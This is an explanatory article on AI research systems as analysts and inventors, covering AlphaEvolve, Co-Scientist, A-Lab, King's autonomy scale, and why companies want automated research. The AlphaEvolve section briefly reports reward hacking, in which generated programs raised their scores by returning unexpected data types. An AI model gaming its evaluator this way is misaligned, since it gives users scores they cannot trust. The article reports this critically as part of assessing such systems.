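# General learning systems as analysts and inventors: what companies and governments want from them, and the risks of delegating research

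## What is an automated analyst or inventor, and where does the idea come from?

A general learning system is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that learns from data and that people can use for many kinds of problems, unlike a program built for one task. Companies and governments are now paying for these systems to work as analysts and inventors.

Suppose a battery manufacturer finds that its cells lose charge in cold weather, and wants to know why and how to fix it. An automated analyst would answer from information that already exists. It would search the company's test records, the suppliers' data sheets and the published chemistry, write and run statistical code, and report that the losses occur mostly in cells with one electrolyte (the liquid that carries charge inside the cell), citing the records that show this. An automated inventor would go on to propose electrolytes that nobody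 has tried. It would send a batch of recipes to a test rig, use the measurements to choose the next batch, and stop when a cell made with one of them held its charge at minus twenty degrees.

The inventor cannot work without something that scores its proposals, in this case the test rig. This is called the evaluator, and it may be an experiment, a program, a proof checker or a person. An analyst's report also needs an evaluator, but often that is just the reader.

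A much simpler system illustrates the other basic terms. DeepMind, the AI company that Demis Hassabis co-founded in 2010 and Google bought in 2014, spent its early years on programs that learned to play Atari video games. Hassabis (2016) described one of them in the Strachey Lecture at Oxford. The program received the pixels on the screen, about 30,000 numbers per frame, and a single goal, to maximise the score. It had no information about the rules or which object it controlled. At first it lost its three lives at *Space Invaders* immediately, but after a day of play it was, by his account, better than any human. That day of play was training, the repeated adjustment of the numbers inside a program until its output improves. The game's score was the evaluator. The program was an agent, because it took a series of actions towards a goal and observed the result of each before choosing the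 next. In research, an agent's actions might include running code, searching the web or ordering an experiment.

Most present-day research systems are built around a language model, a program that learned to predict what comes next in enormous quantities of text and can therefore answer questions, summarise papers and write code. A research system is the general learning system plus the tools, data and instructions that let it do analysis or research. Delegation means giving the research system a goal and letting it choose the steps. If the battery maker asks for the average loss in each batch, it delegates very little, but if it asks why the cells fail, it also delegates the choice of what to look at, which statistics to run and when to stop. Those choices can determine the answer.

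DeepMind's *Towards the future* describes the aim as a system that can learn to solve a broad range of problems "without being taught how". Hassabis said in an interview that CMSWire published that "general" means able to learn in any domain, but his interviewer pointed out that the models stop learning once training ends. They can look things up, but the underlying model stays the same. So the manufacturer's system arrives already trained, and it can use what it finds out about batteries later only if someone keeps the notes.

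### Solve intelligence, then everything else

Hassabis's 2016 lecture makes a very bold case for building a general learner instead of a good battery program. He saw two obstacles to progress. One was information overload, because scientists have more data, from genomics for example, than they can use. The other was that climate, disease, energy and the economy are so complex that even an Einstein might spend a lifetime mastering one of them and have no time left for new ideas. He made the same point in the Financial Times' *The mind in the machine* (2017), with Alzheimer's disease among the examples. He proposed treating AI as a solution to all the other problems by building a system that can learn in any field, then applying it to each field in turn. On this view, general AI is less a product than a process for turning raw data into usable knowledge. He told the audience that the dream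 was to create AI scientists, or AI-assisted science.

The argument depends on the assumption that the limited capacity of human minds is what holds science back. That is plausible for protein chemistry or climate, but less obvious for the battery maker, whose main constraint may be the number of test rigs it owns or the months it takes to age a cell. A better learner would help the battery maker only up to a point.

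The lecture restated DeepMind's founding plan. At Stanford, sixteen years after he first pitched the plan to investors, Hassabis summarized it as "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else" (McDowell, 2026). The plan confused people, he said, but the founders meant it. By solving intelligence, he meant building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. By everything else, he meant the big questions of science and medicine, though he now includes ordinary productivity as well. He said the broad arcs of the plan had gone "unbelievably well".

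That is a founder's assessment of his own company, and the steps did not happen in the planned order. Earlier the same year, in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis said he did not think the systems of the day were close to AGI, so step one was unfinished. Yet the most celebrated success of step two, the protein program AlphaFold, had already won a Nobel Prize. AlphaFold only predicts the shapes of molecules, so it is not a general learning system. The method behind it was general, and DeepMind had carried it over from games. AlphaFold is therefore better evidence that a team of experts can adapt general methods to a well-chosen problem than that a general system can do science.

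### From DENDRAL to language-model agents

The ambition to automate discovery is much older than DeepMind. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces it to DENDRAL, a Stanford project of the 1960s and 1970s under the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. DENDRAL worked out the structure of molecules from mass spectra, which record the weights of the fragments that a molecule breaks into. It searched through candidate structures using chemical rules that the team had collected from experts. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), who built it, describe it in *DENDRAL* as "the first expert system for scientific hypothesis formation". An expert system is a program that applies the explicit knowledge of specialists. A sequel, Meta-DENDRAL, learned some of the rules from examples. Both programs relied on knowledge of chemistry, so neither was useful in other fields, and a version for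 geology would have had to be built from scratch after interviewing geologists.

BACON, developed by Patrick Langley, Herbert Simon and others, needed far less knowledge of its subject. It took tables of numbers and looked for ratios, products and differences that stayed constant. For example, Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and takes 11.86 years to complete an orbit. Distance divided by period is 1 for the Earth but 0.44 for Jupiter, so that ratio is not constant. The cube of the distance divided by the square of the period is about 1 for both planets, since 5.2 cubed and 11.86 squared are both about 141. This is Kepler's third law. BACON could rediscover laws of this kind, which DENDRAL could not, but a person still had to choose which quantities, such as distance and period, to put in the table.

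A precursor of the automated analyst appeared in the same decade. In 1986 Don Swanson connected two sets of medical papers that did not refer to each other. One set linked fish oil to changes in blood viscosity, and the other linked blood viscosity to Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of circulation in the fingers and toes. No publication had linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome. Swanson argued that new hypotheses may already lie scattered across the literature, unnoticed because nobody can read it all.

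All of these worked on data that people had already collected. In 1990 Jan Żytkow and colleagues gave an AI system direct control of laboratory equipment for the first time, so a program could gather new evidence. King's group later built Adam, a "robot scientist", to study what yeast genes do. The group represented background biology and rival hypotheses in formal logic. Adam chose experiments that would distinguish between the hypotheses, ran them with laboratory robots, and used the results to update the probability of each hypothesis. King considers his group's system the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way. Its successor, Eve, worked on early-stage drug discovery and put less emphasis on explicit hypotheses. It repeatedly screened compounds and learned from the results which ones to try next. Eve's design became that of the self-driving laboratory, in which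 software repeatedly chooses, runs and analyses physical experiments.

Adam and Eve did not transfer to other kinds of problems either. Adam could choose only among growth experiments on yeast, and Eve only among compounds and assay conditions that people had set up for it. In 2016 Hassabis described the same limitation in Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in the 1990s. He said it could not have played noughts and crosses without being completely reprogrammed.

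AlphaFold broke with this tradition by learning from examples. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and that shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment could take a graduate student an entire PhD (Hassabis and Manyika, 2024, *AI will help us understand very fabric of reality*). An average protein has roughly 10<sup>300</sup> possible shapes, far too many to check one by one. AlphaFold trained on about 150,000 known structures and learned which folds are plausible, so it needed to search only a tiny fraction of the possible shapes. DeepMind's program AlphaGo had done much the same with moves in the board game Go. Within about a year, the AlphaFold team had predicted structures for all 200 million proteins known to science.

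In his 2026 conversation with Manyika, Hassabis said this recipe works only on problems that have an enormous space of possible answers, a clear objective to maximise or minimise, and enough data or a simulator that can produce some. He thinks many problems meet these conditions. The search for a better electrolyte probably does, but a government's question about whether a school reform was worth the money does not, because people disagree about what to maximise.

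Language-model agents can work on questions from many fields, unlike AlphaFold, which could only handle questions about molecular structure. People have written about nearly every field, so a language model starts with some knowledge of nearly all of them, and it takes requests in plain English. Coscientist, a 2023 chemistry system, combined a language model with web search, code execution and laboratory automation to design and perform chemical experiments. Later examples include the similarly named but separate Co-Scientist, whose agents generate, debate and rank biomedical hypotheses, and AlphaEvolve, which combines language models with evolutionary search. But King notes that such systems can produce false statements, invalid reasoning and references to papers that do not exist.

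### How much of the research runs by itself

Vendors and laboratories call very different products autonomous. King proposes a single scale, from 0 to 5, for how much of the scientific process runs without human intervention. The examples below use his definitions to rate known systems and the battery case, though some of the ratings are debatable.

| Level | What the system does | What people still do | Example |
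|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No scientific autonomy | Performs only the calculation or search that someone requests | Formulate the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions | A statistics package that fits a curve to the battery data |
| 1: Task autonomy | Carries out one bounded task | Define the task, supply the inputs, interpret the result | AlphaFold |
| 2: Workflow autonomy | Links several tasks and may propose hypotheses or experiments | Select, approve and pass information between steps | Co-Scientist |
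| 3: Closed-loop autonomy | Selects and runs experiments, analyses them and updates its model, within a fixed question | Set the objective, the available actions and the limits | Eve |
| 4: Research-programme autonomy | Formulates subsidiary questions and pursues them across a broad field | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points | No settled case; a system that received only a budget, review dates and the goal of better cold-weather storage would qualify |
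| 5: Open-ended scientific autonomy | Identifies important problems and creates new concepts and methods | Nothing within the process of discovery | None; a system with no knowledge later than 1910 that arrived at general relativity would be a candidate |

Hassabis has suggested the last example as a test for AGI, and he said in early 2026 that current systems would clearly fail it. Level 4 is harder to judge. The AI Scientist, a program that goes from an idea in machine learning to a finished paper, covers many of the steps, but only in software. King finds that the program's insights stay close to the code it starts from.

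King insists that the scale measures only human intervention. He wants separate assessments of how well a system performs, how often it errs, how wide a range of problems it can handle, how much its discoveries matter and how much damage it could do. A Level 3 system may make an important discovery, he writes, while a Level 5 system may produce work that is trivial or wrong. AlphaFold sits near the bottom of the scale, yet work on it won a Nobel Prize. A very capable system may also rank low because an institution supervises it closely for safety or legal reasons. A buyer who hears that a product is "fully autonomous" learns how seldom a person will step in, but not whether the product is reliable enough to run with so little supervision.

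King believes that the field is ahead of schedule for automating Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050, but in August 2026 he judged that no existing system matched the breadth, depth and open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist. His reason is that people still settle most of what matters in advance: the domain, the instruments, the terms in which a system can state a hypothesis, and the measure of success. Hassabis sees nearly the same gap. He calls asking the right question the hardest part of science, and for the next decade or so he expects hypotheses to come from human experts, with AI making those experts perhaps ten or a hundred times more efficient. The robot Adam was already generating hypotheses by 2009, but it could only form them in a logic that King's group had supplied, and only about yeast genes, the subject the group had picked.

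## How does such a system turn a goal and data into a result?

Most research systems repeat the same cycle, whatever the field. A person states a goal. The system generates candidate answers, an evaluator scores them, and the system keeps the best ones and varies them to make the next batch. For the battery maker, a variation might be a little more of one solvent and a little less of another. After enough rounds, the system stops and reports the best candidates it has kept.

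A small mathematical problem illustrates the cycle. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ask how many lines one can draw between 50 points without forming a triangle or a loop of four lines. The standard method starts with a random drawing and counts its lines, subtracting a penalty for each forbidden shape. It then adds or removes one line, counts again, and keeps the change if the score went up. This is called hill-climbing. Like a walker who only goes uphill, the method stops at the first peak it reaches, which may not be the highest. Larger systems therefore keep many good candidates at once and make bigger changes to them.

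People still supply the goal, the rules for what counts as a candidate, and usually the evaluator. Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reviewed the systems that developers call AI scientists and found that most involve people only in setting the goal at the start and checking the work at the end. They also gave an agent built on GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, a tool for asking its user questions. The agent used the tool once in ten research tasks. When instructed to ask before every action, it asked 92 questions and scored 0.24, against 0.39 for an agent without the tool. The replies were automatic messages telling it to continue, so the lower score is weak evidence of what a helpful expert could have added. But it is worrying that the agent asked only one question when left to choose, because it tended to make assumptions when something was missing or ambiguous. If the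 battery maker words its goal badly, it should not expect the system to ask what it meant.

### AlphaEvolve: a language model edits programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for better computer programs. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), its user provides a description of the problem in ordinary language, a first program and an evaluation function. The first program is usually a naive one that solves the problem badly. The evaluation function is code that runs any candidate program and returns its scores, and AlphaEvolve cannot modify it.

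The software then takes some of the better-scoring programs from its database and asks a language model to write changed versions. The evaluator runs each new program, and its score helps determine whether the program appears in later prompts. The user watches the best score, which typically climbs fast at first and then flattens. A run can last several days and produce tens of thousands of programs.

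Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that uses a fast model, Gemini Flash, to produce many ideas and a stronger one, Gemini Pro, to produce better ones. Georgiev and colleagues found that runs using only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in cheap ones, perhaps because a weaker model's suggestions add variety. The cheap model beat the best published result on one fairly easy problem for a few dollars, but on a harder problem it never found the most elaborate constructions.

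A language model call takes far more computation than a small change such as adding a line to a drawing, so using one for every change would be wasteful. Georgiev and colleagues mostly had AlphaEvolve write programs that themselves search for an answer. Each program starts from the best object found so far and runs for a fixed time, say 100 seconds. Its score is the score of the best object it finds. One slow call to the language model can thus start a search through millions of candidates. Programs that search widely tend to score well early on, but programs that make fine adjustments tend to overtake them later.

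AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The school method for multiplying two four-by-four matrices uses 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A four-by-four matrix is also a two-by-two arrangement of smaller matrices, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers (numbers that may include the square root of minus one).

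Saving one multiplication in 49 adds up for large matrices, because the entries can themselves be matrices and the saving repeats at every level. The number of multiplications needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices then rises roughly as n<sup>2.792</sup> instead of n<sup>2.807</sup>. This mathematical improvement does not necessarily make any chip run faster, since additions and moving data also take time.

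Mathematicians outside Google soon improved on it. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas and Pernet, 2025) transforms the method so that it needs only rational numbers (whole numbers and fractions). Dumas and Pernet also point out that an earlier method needed just 47 multiplications, but that method works only in arithmetic where one plus one equals zero.

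The data-centre result is less elegant but probably worth more money. AlphaEvolve found a simple rule for Borg, the program that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Google DeepMind says the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources and had been in use for over a year when it was announced. It also says AlphaEvolve made one important calculation in the Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The difference between those two figures is a useful warning to buyers of such systems that a large gain on what the evaluator measures can be a small gain overall.

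On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in roughly 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. Georgiev and colleagues tested it on 67 problems and published the failures as well. They found that the system works best when the score is smooth, meaning a slightly better candidate gets a slightly better score, and sometimes performs poorly otherwise.

One team took a few hours on average to set up a problem, but it included one of AlphaEvolve's developers. Google's own subject experts spent many months learning how to state problems in a form the system could use. One of their problems was how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in many dimensions. Asking directly for an arrangement of spheres worked less well than asking for a timed search that improved on earlier arrangements. Bäuerle and colleagues then watched 11 outside mathematicians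 run more than 2,300 experiments over three months. The mathematicians often worked out what they wanted to ask only after seeing results. Earlier users had also found reward hacking, in which a program scores well without doing what the user wanted. Some programs raised their score by returning an unexpected type of data.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), published a year after the launch, adds uses outside computing and pure mathematics. In one, AlphaEvolve improved a model that plans the flow of power through an electricity grid, raising the share of cases in which the model found a workable plan from 14% to over 88%. Any Google Cloud customer has been able to use the system since July 2026. The customer still has to write the evaluator, according to *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026).

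Their examples come from satisfied customers, but one shows that an evaluator can include a business decision. Coolblue, an online retailer, used AlphaEvolve to improve its demand forecasts. The evaluator combined the forecast errors over the next seven days and the next 28, and added a strict penalty for forecasting too little, because Coolblue had decided that running out of stock is worse than having too much. AlphaEvolve improved the forecast by over 5%, but Coolblue had to choose the measure first, since AlphaEvolve could not have found that decision about stock by searching.

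### Co-Scientist: agents debate hypotheses

No program can run a biological hypothesis and return a score, so Co-Scientist uses language models as judges. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of several agents, all running the same Google language model with different instructions. A scientist describes the research goal in ordinary language, with any limits on cost or equipment. The Generation agent reads papers and proposes hypotheses. The Reflection agent reviews them as a journal referee might, and the Ranking agent compares them in pairs. The Evolution agent combines, simplifies or extends the winners. It never overwrites an old hypothesis, so a good idea is not lost if its revision is worse.

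Another agent, Meta-review, looks for recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' instructions. Suppose the goal is a drug for a brain disease, and nine in ten reviews include the criticism that the candidate drug cannot pass from the blood into the brain. Every later review should then check for this problem. The system learns only in the way a laboratory does when it adds a line to its checklist. A Supervisor agent allocates computing time and decides when to stop.

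The reviewers need access to the literature to judge novelty. When the team gave the Reflection agent ideas that had already been published, it rated their novelty at 6.14 out of 10 without a search tool and 2.38 with one.

### Ranking by tournament

The Ranking agent uses Elo ratings, a system that chess players use. Each new hypothesis starts with a rating of 1200. When hypothesis A meets hypothesis B, the formula for A's expected chance of winning is

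E = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(R<sub>B</sub> − R<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

where R<sub>A</sub> and R<sub>B</sub> are the two ratings. If A has 1200 and B has 1000, the exponent is −200/400, or −0.5. Ten to the power −0.5 is about 0.32, so E is 1/1.32, or 76%.

After the match, each rating changes by K × (result − expected result), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. K controls how fast ratings move, and 32 is a common value in chess. If A wins as expected, it gains 32 × 0.24, about 8 points, and B loses the same. If B wins, it gains 32 × 0.76, about 24 points, and A loses the same, leaving A at 1176 and B at 1024. A hypothesis that keeps beating strong opponents rises quickly, while later losses tend to erase the gain from a single lucky win.

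*EvoScientist* (2026), which describes another research system that uses a tournament, gives the practical reason for the method. A judge only has to say which of two ideas is better, without scoring each on a consistent scale. The ranking can also stabilize even if individual judgments are noisy.

But a stable ranking measures which hypotheses the judges prefer, and those may be false. If every judge relies on the same mistaken theory of a disease, hypotheses that assume the theory will win, and another thousand matches will only make their high ratings more secure. This is a serious problem when all the judges are copies of one language model. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, points out that these tournaments take place before any external check.

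Gottweis and colleagues note that their ratings do not rest on independent ground truth. Across 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses rose the longer the system ran. The team also asked experts to compare Co-Scientist with three ordinary language models on 11 biomedical problems, without telling them which system had written what. The experts ranked Co-Scientist best on average, but its average rank of 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst, was only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from random ranking. Eleven problems is also a very small sample.

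### What happened in the laboratory

The better evidence comes from experiments, the first of which were on acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. Co-Scientist searched 2,300 approved drugs for possible treatments. Cancer specialists looked at its 30 highest-ranked suggestions and picked five to test on cells in dishes. Three of the five reduced the survival of the cancer cells, and two did little or nothing. This result depended on both the system's ranking and the specialists' judgment, and nobody tested what the specialists would have picked on their own. One of the three, binimetinib, had already shown limited benefit in a trial with heavily treated patients, though Co-Scientist proposed it for patients at an earlier stage.

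Next the team asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer. Experts chose three of the suggestions, and one, KIRA6, had a clear effect. A concentration of 10 nanomolar halved growth in one type of leukaemia cell. It took 180 nanomolar to do the same in non-cancerous comparison cells, so there seems to be a range of doses that would harm the cancer and mostly spare other cells. The paper emphasises this eighteenfold gap. However, it took 870 and 1,750 nanomolar to halve growth in two of the other three leukaemia types, so for those cancers the drug would harm the comparison cells at doses too low to work.

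The team also tested seven drug combinations in two types of leukaemia cell. Five combinations were synergistic in one type, meaning that the drugs did more together than their separate effects would predict. Three were synergistic in the other type, and only two were synergistic in both. In separate work on liver scarring, Co-Scientist proposed three treatment targets, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in small, lab-grown clumps of human liver tissue.

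These are promising leads, and they took little human time to produce. For the leukaemia study, an expert spent less than an hour writing the request and about three hours reviewing the suggestions. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns that people can mistake a hypothesis worth testing for a broader discovery, and these results seem best read as hypotheses. A drug that kills cells in a dish may never reach the tumour in a patient, or may be toxic to the patient.

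In the most famous test, biologists at Imperial College London asked Co-Scientist a question they had answered in work not yet published. They had wanted to know how nearly identical pieces of DNA carrying genes for antibiotic resistance had reached many different species of bacteria. These pieces travel between bacteria inside a protein shell, but they need a tail to get into a new cell. Viruses that infect bacteria, called phages, have such tails. Two days after they asked, Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched the biologists' answer, which was that the DNA can use tails from many different phages and so can enter many kinds of bacteria.

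The objection is that much of this was already in print. New Scientist reported in 2025 that the same group had published a paper in 2023 showing that these pieces of DNA take tails from phages, and that the system had received that paper. The remaining step was to see that the tails could come from a wider range of phages than the group had first thought. José Penadés, who led the work, replied that the parts had been published separately and that the system put them together.

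His reply is fair, but it makes the claim more modest. Don Swanson did something similar with fish oil in 1986, and it was useful, but this is less impressive than working out a mechanism from what Gottweis and colleagues call "minimal background information". The question was also a large hint, since the biologists already knew it had a good answer.

### A-Lab: software chooses the next experiment

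In a self-driving laboratory such as King's Eve, instruments score each test. The difficult part is choosing what to test next, because each test takes hours and uses up material.

Suppose the battery maker's software has tested 20 electrolytes. It predicts that one untested electrolyte would keep 80% of its charge in the cold, give or take 2 points, and that a second would keep 76%, give or take 8. A cautious program would test the first. Many programs instead add the uncertainty to the prediction, which gives 82 for the first and 84 for the second, so they test the second. If it does badly, the program can still use the result to lower its predictions for similar recipes, about which it had little information.

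A-Lab, at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, used a loop like this to make inorganic powders. Its software started with compounds that calculations predicted to be stable, and proposed recipes modelled on those in published papers. Robots mixed and heated the ingredients. An X-ray instrument measured the product, and software estimated how much of the intended compound it contained. If there was too little, the system used what it had learned from the failed reaction to choose another recipe. In 2023 its builders reported that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted.

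Other chemists, among them Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, concluded from the X-ray data that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that the automated analysis was poor and often missed disorder. Two compounds can contain the same elements in the same proportions, with the metal atoms in fixed places in one and mixed at random in the other. The calculations had predicted the ordered versions, but the critics thought about two-thirds of the supposed successes were probably known disordered versions. A-Lab's builders replied that they had set out to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that a person could analyse the data better.

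*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) reports that a formal correction to a widely cited autonomous materials project has since redescribed its "novel" compounds as new to a prediction platform, not new to science. The correction also removed one compound that had leaked from the training data. The paper's summary does not name the project, but the description fits A-Lab. Nobody disputes that the robots mixed and heated the powders. Critics argued that the evaluator did badly at both identifying the resulting materials and deciding whether anyone had made them before.

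### Why the evaluator sets the limit

Ferreira da Silva and colleagues argue that the hard part is now verifying a candidate discovery rather than producing it. How hard it is to verify depends very much on the kind of question.

A proof checker such as Lean comes closest to settling whether a result is correct, because it checks every step of a mathematical proof against the rules of logic. AlphaEvolve's scores cover only the cases that its evaluator runs, so a formula that works in all of them may still fail in others. In one problem about geometry with finitely many points, AlphaEvolve found a general construction, a second Google system, Deep Think, proved that it always works, and a third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean. A person then only has to check that the formal statement is the one they meant and decide whether it was worth proving.

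A speed test is also quick and exact. If each test takes 100 seconds, one machine can score 864 programs a day. But the test only measures how fast a program runs on the chosen examples, and customers may use the program differently. It also needs a separate test of correctness, because a program that does nothing would get the best score. When AlphaEvolve proposed removing parts of a circuit in one of Google's chips, the new design had to pass checks that it still computed the same thing.

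Laboratory assays are much slower. In the leukaemia combination tests, the cells were exposed to the drugs for three to four days, which allows about 90 to 120 rounds a year, though each round can include many samples. The assay also measures only the growth of cells in a dish, whereas patients want to know whether they will live longer.

A policy question, such as the value of a school reform, may have no quick test. Even if people agreed on what to maximise, the pupils would take years to grow up, and many other things would change in the meantime. A ministry could still run the cycle, for example by having language models debate 50 proposed reforms overnight and publishing a rating for each in the morning. But it would have to try the top-rated reform in some schools and wait to find out whether it taught more children to read.

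## Why do companies want research and analysis automated?

Companies buy or build research systems for four main reasons: to spend less on analysis, to search through more possible products, to sell discovery as a service, and to reach a result before a rival. A company may have all four reasons, and which ones it has affects how much checking it will pay for.

### Cheaper and faster analysis

The most common reason may well be that companies have routine work they want automated. Jason Girzadas, chief executive of the consulting firm Deloitte US, says AI agents come up in every conversation he has with senior executives. He says Deloitte's own finance department uses them for "very mundane processes" such as managing expenses and working capital, the money a firm needs for its day-to-day bills. His remarks appeared as a sponsor's message in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google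 through an innovator's dilemma* (2026), so they are advertising, and he gave no figure for what Deloitte had saved.

Economists at the Brookings Institution and the US Federal Reserve summarise case studies of generative AI, which produces text, images or code, in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026). Companies in finance, healthcare, electricity and the information sector all looked for ways to cut costs with it. Programmers adopted it quickly, but regulation, skill shortages and high costs often hindered adoption elsewhere, and some attempts have disappointed so far. Large firms seem much keener than small ones. A US Census Bureau survey found about 17% of firms using any kind of AI in March 2026, while the consulting firm McKinsey, whose survey includes many more large corporations, had reported 88% a few months earlier.

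Lower prices also change which questions a company investigates. Suppose an engineer at the battery maker needs three days to find out why a batch of cells failed, at $600 a day. The company will investigate only when it expects the answer to be worth more than $1,800. If a research system can do the job for $20, the company can investigate nearly every batch. But if the engineer then spends a day checking the system's report, the total price is $620, of which $600 is for checking. As the analysis gets cheaper, the company will be more tempted to skip the check.

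### A larger search for products

Drug companies have an obvious use for a larger search. Hassabis told Fortune that getting from a target in the body to a market-ready drug takes ten years on average and costs billions of dollars, and that only about 10% of drugs succeed. He also runs Isomorphic, a drug company that grew out of AlphaFold. It plans to search for and design drugs almost entirely by computer, which he says is hundreds or thousands of times more efficient than laboratory work, and to use the laboratory only to confirm results. In early 2026 Isomorphic had about 17 drug programmes and planned to have hundreds eventually. Hassabis hoped to start moving its first cancer drugs towards clinical trials by the end of the year.

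Those figures are his, and the efficiency applies only to the search. If searching takes four of the ten years (an invented split), making it a thousand times faster still leaves six years of other work. Albergotti (2026), in *Why OpenAI's drug royalties proposal won't work*, argues that trials are the main bottleneck in medicine, since they keep getting more expensive while success rates fall. He reports that drugs designed with AI generally do better in phase 1 trials, which test safety, but are no more likely to win approval. If he is right, a company that generates ten times as many candidates will mostly have more failures to pay for. It would gain more by choosing candidates better. At a 10% success rate, it has to test ten on average for each drug it sells, but at 20% it would need only five.

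The American drug company Eli Lilly has signed contracts with AI companies under which it will pay most of the maximum price only if drug candidates become medicines. According to *Big Pharma Bets Big on AI*, it agreed to pay Insilico Medicine, a Hong Kong company that uses generative AI in drug discovery, up to $2.75 billion for exclusive rights to drugs not yet tested in humans. Lilly pays $115 million of that, about 4%, at the start, and the rest depends on how the drugs fare in development, with regulators and in the market. In April 2026 Lilly also agreed to pay Profluent, an AI company looking for new ways to edit DNA, up to $2.25 billion if Profluent's drugs reach certain milestones, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lilly, Profluent Ink Deal on AI Drugs Worth Up to $2.25 Billion* (2026).

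### A method of inventing

A new drug treats a limited number of diseases, but a better way of finding drugs could lead to many drugs, and a learning method that helps find drugs may also help develop batteries. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 2018) makes this an economic argument. It uses a phrase from the economist Zvi Griliches, who studied hybrid corn in the 1950s and called it "the invention of a method of inventing". Breeders had concentrated on corn that fertilised itself until they learned that crossing different lines gave better plants. They could then repeat the procedure to produce varieties suited to many regions.

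A method of inventing may be useful in only one field. Software for analysing brain scans, for example, transformed research on the brain but has little use elsewhere. A general-purpose technology, such as the electric motor, spreads through many industries, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in them. Cockburn and colleagues argue that deep learning, the machine-learning technique behind AlphaFold and language models, may be both a general-purpose technology and a method of inventing. They compare it to the optical lens, which was useful in spectacles and also changed science through the telescope and the microscope.

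Their argument depends on the cost of searching. Much research consists of trying one thing after another, and each attempt takes skilled labour. A trained model costs a lot to build but very little for each additional use. Suppose the battery maker pays $500 to test an electrolyte by hand, while a predictive model costs $200,000 to build and $1 for each electrolyte it assesses. Assessing 100 electrolytes would cost $50,000 by hand and $200,100 with the model, while assessing 10,000 would cost $5 million by hand and $210,000 with the model. These figures are invented and leave out the cost of testing the model's top candidates, but they illustrate why models save money on large searches and move spending from researchers' wages to software and data.

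Cockburn and colleagues sorted about 96,000 AI publications by method and subject to see whether deep learning was spreading like a general-purpose technology. By 2015 nearly two-thirds were in fields beyond computer science, and the number of applied papers on learning methods had more than doubled in seven years. This is decent evidence that many fields were adopting the method, but a count of papers cannot show that their research became more productive. Cockburn and colleagues also noted in 2018 that no drug found with the new approaches had yet reached the market.

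In 2026, Baily and colleagues asked the same question about generative AI and gave a cautious yes. They think it could help researchers fill in missing or blurred observations, analyse text, run experiments on simulated copies of real systems, and draft papers and grant applications. They leave open whether the drafting saves more time than people spend correcting the drafts. They also found that since 2023 about 60 public companies a quarter have mentioned AI near words such as "research" or "discover" in their conference calls. This is weak evidence, since a company can easily mention AI.

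Several things could delay or limit the productivity gains from generative AI. Computing costs had begun to fall by the end of the 1940s, but productivity surged only some fifty years later, and companies may again be slow to reorganise. Researchers also disagree about whether generative AI learns the underlying structure of the world or only a large collection of rules of thumb, which might be enough to pick a good electrolyte but not to discover a new law of chemistry. Companies are also building data centres that could lose much of their value if demand falls short. Older machine learning already contributes to productivity growth, and if that contribution is fading, generative AI has to replace it before growth can speed up.

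The method-of-invention thesis also implies that companies will compete for data. If everyone can use the same algorithm, the advantage goes to whoever has the best examples to train it on. Cockburn and colleagues predicted that firms would race to build large private collections, and that the winner in each field might keep its lead without a patent. The battery maker's records of failed cells could be such a collection, because they don't appear in the public text used to train models. A competitor may have equally useful records of how cells behave in heat. A model trained on both sets would probably beat either company's own, but neither company wants to help the other, so each trains only on its own data. Cockburn and colleagues worry that dividing data this way would slow innovation throughout an industry.

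Language models have not removed the problem. Once developers have used the most informative public text, such as scientific articles, each extra page helps less. Baily and colleagues describe further training on private data as one remedy. The leading AI companies also sell access to their strongest models and keep many of the details secret, so the basic algorithms are no longer as public as Cockburn and colleagues assumed. These companies compete for computing power too. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), calls it the scarcest resource in AI. So a drug company with excellent data may still have to rent a model, and the AI company that built it may need data from others.

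### Selling discovery as a service

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have started selling to scientists. In April 2026, OpenAI released an early version of GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Takes on Google With New AI Model Aimed at Drug Discovery* (2026) names the drugmakers Amgen and Moderna among the first users. In June, Anthropic launched Claude Science, a platform that connects scientific databases, analysis tools and agents.

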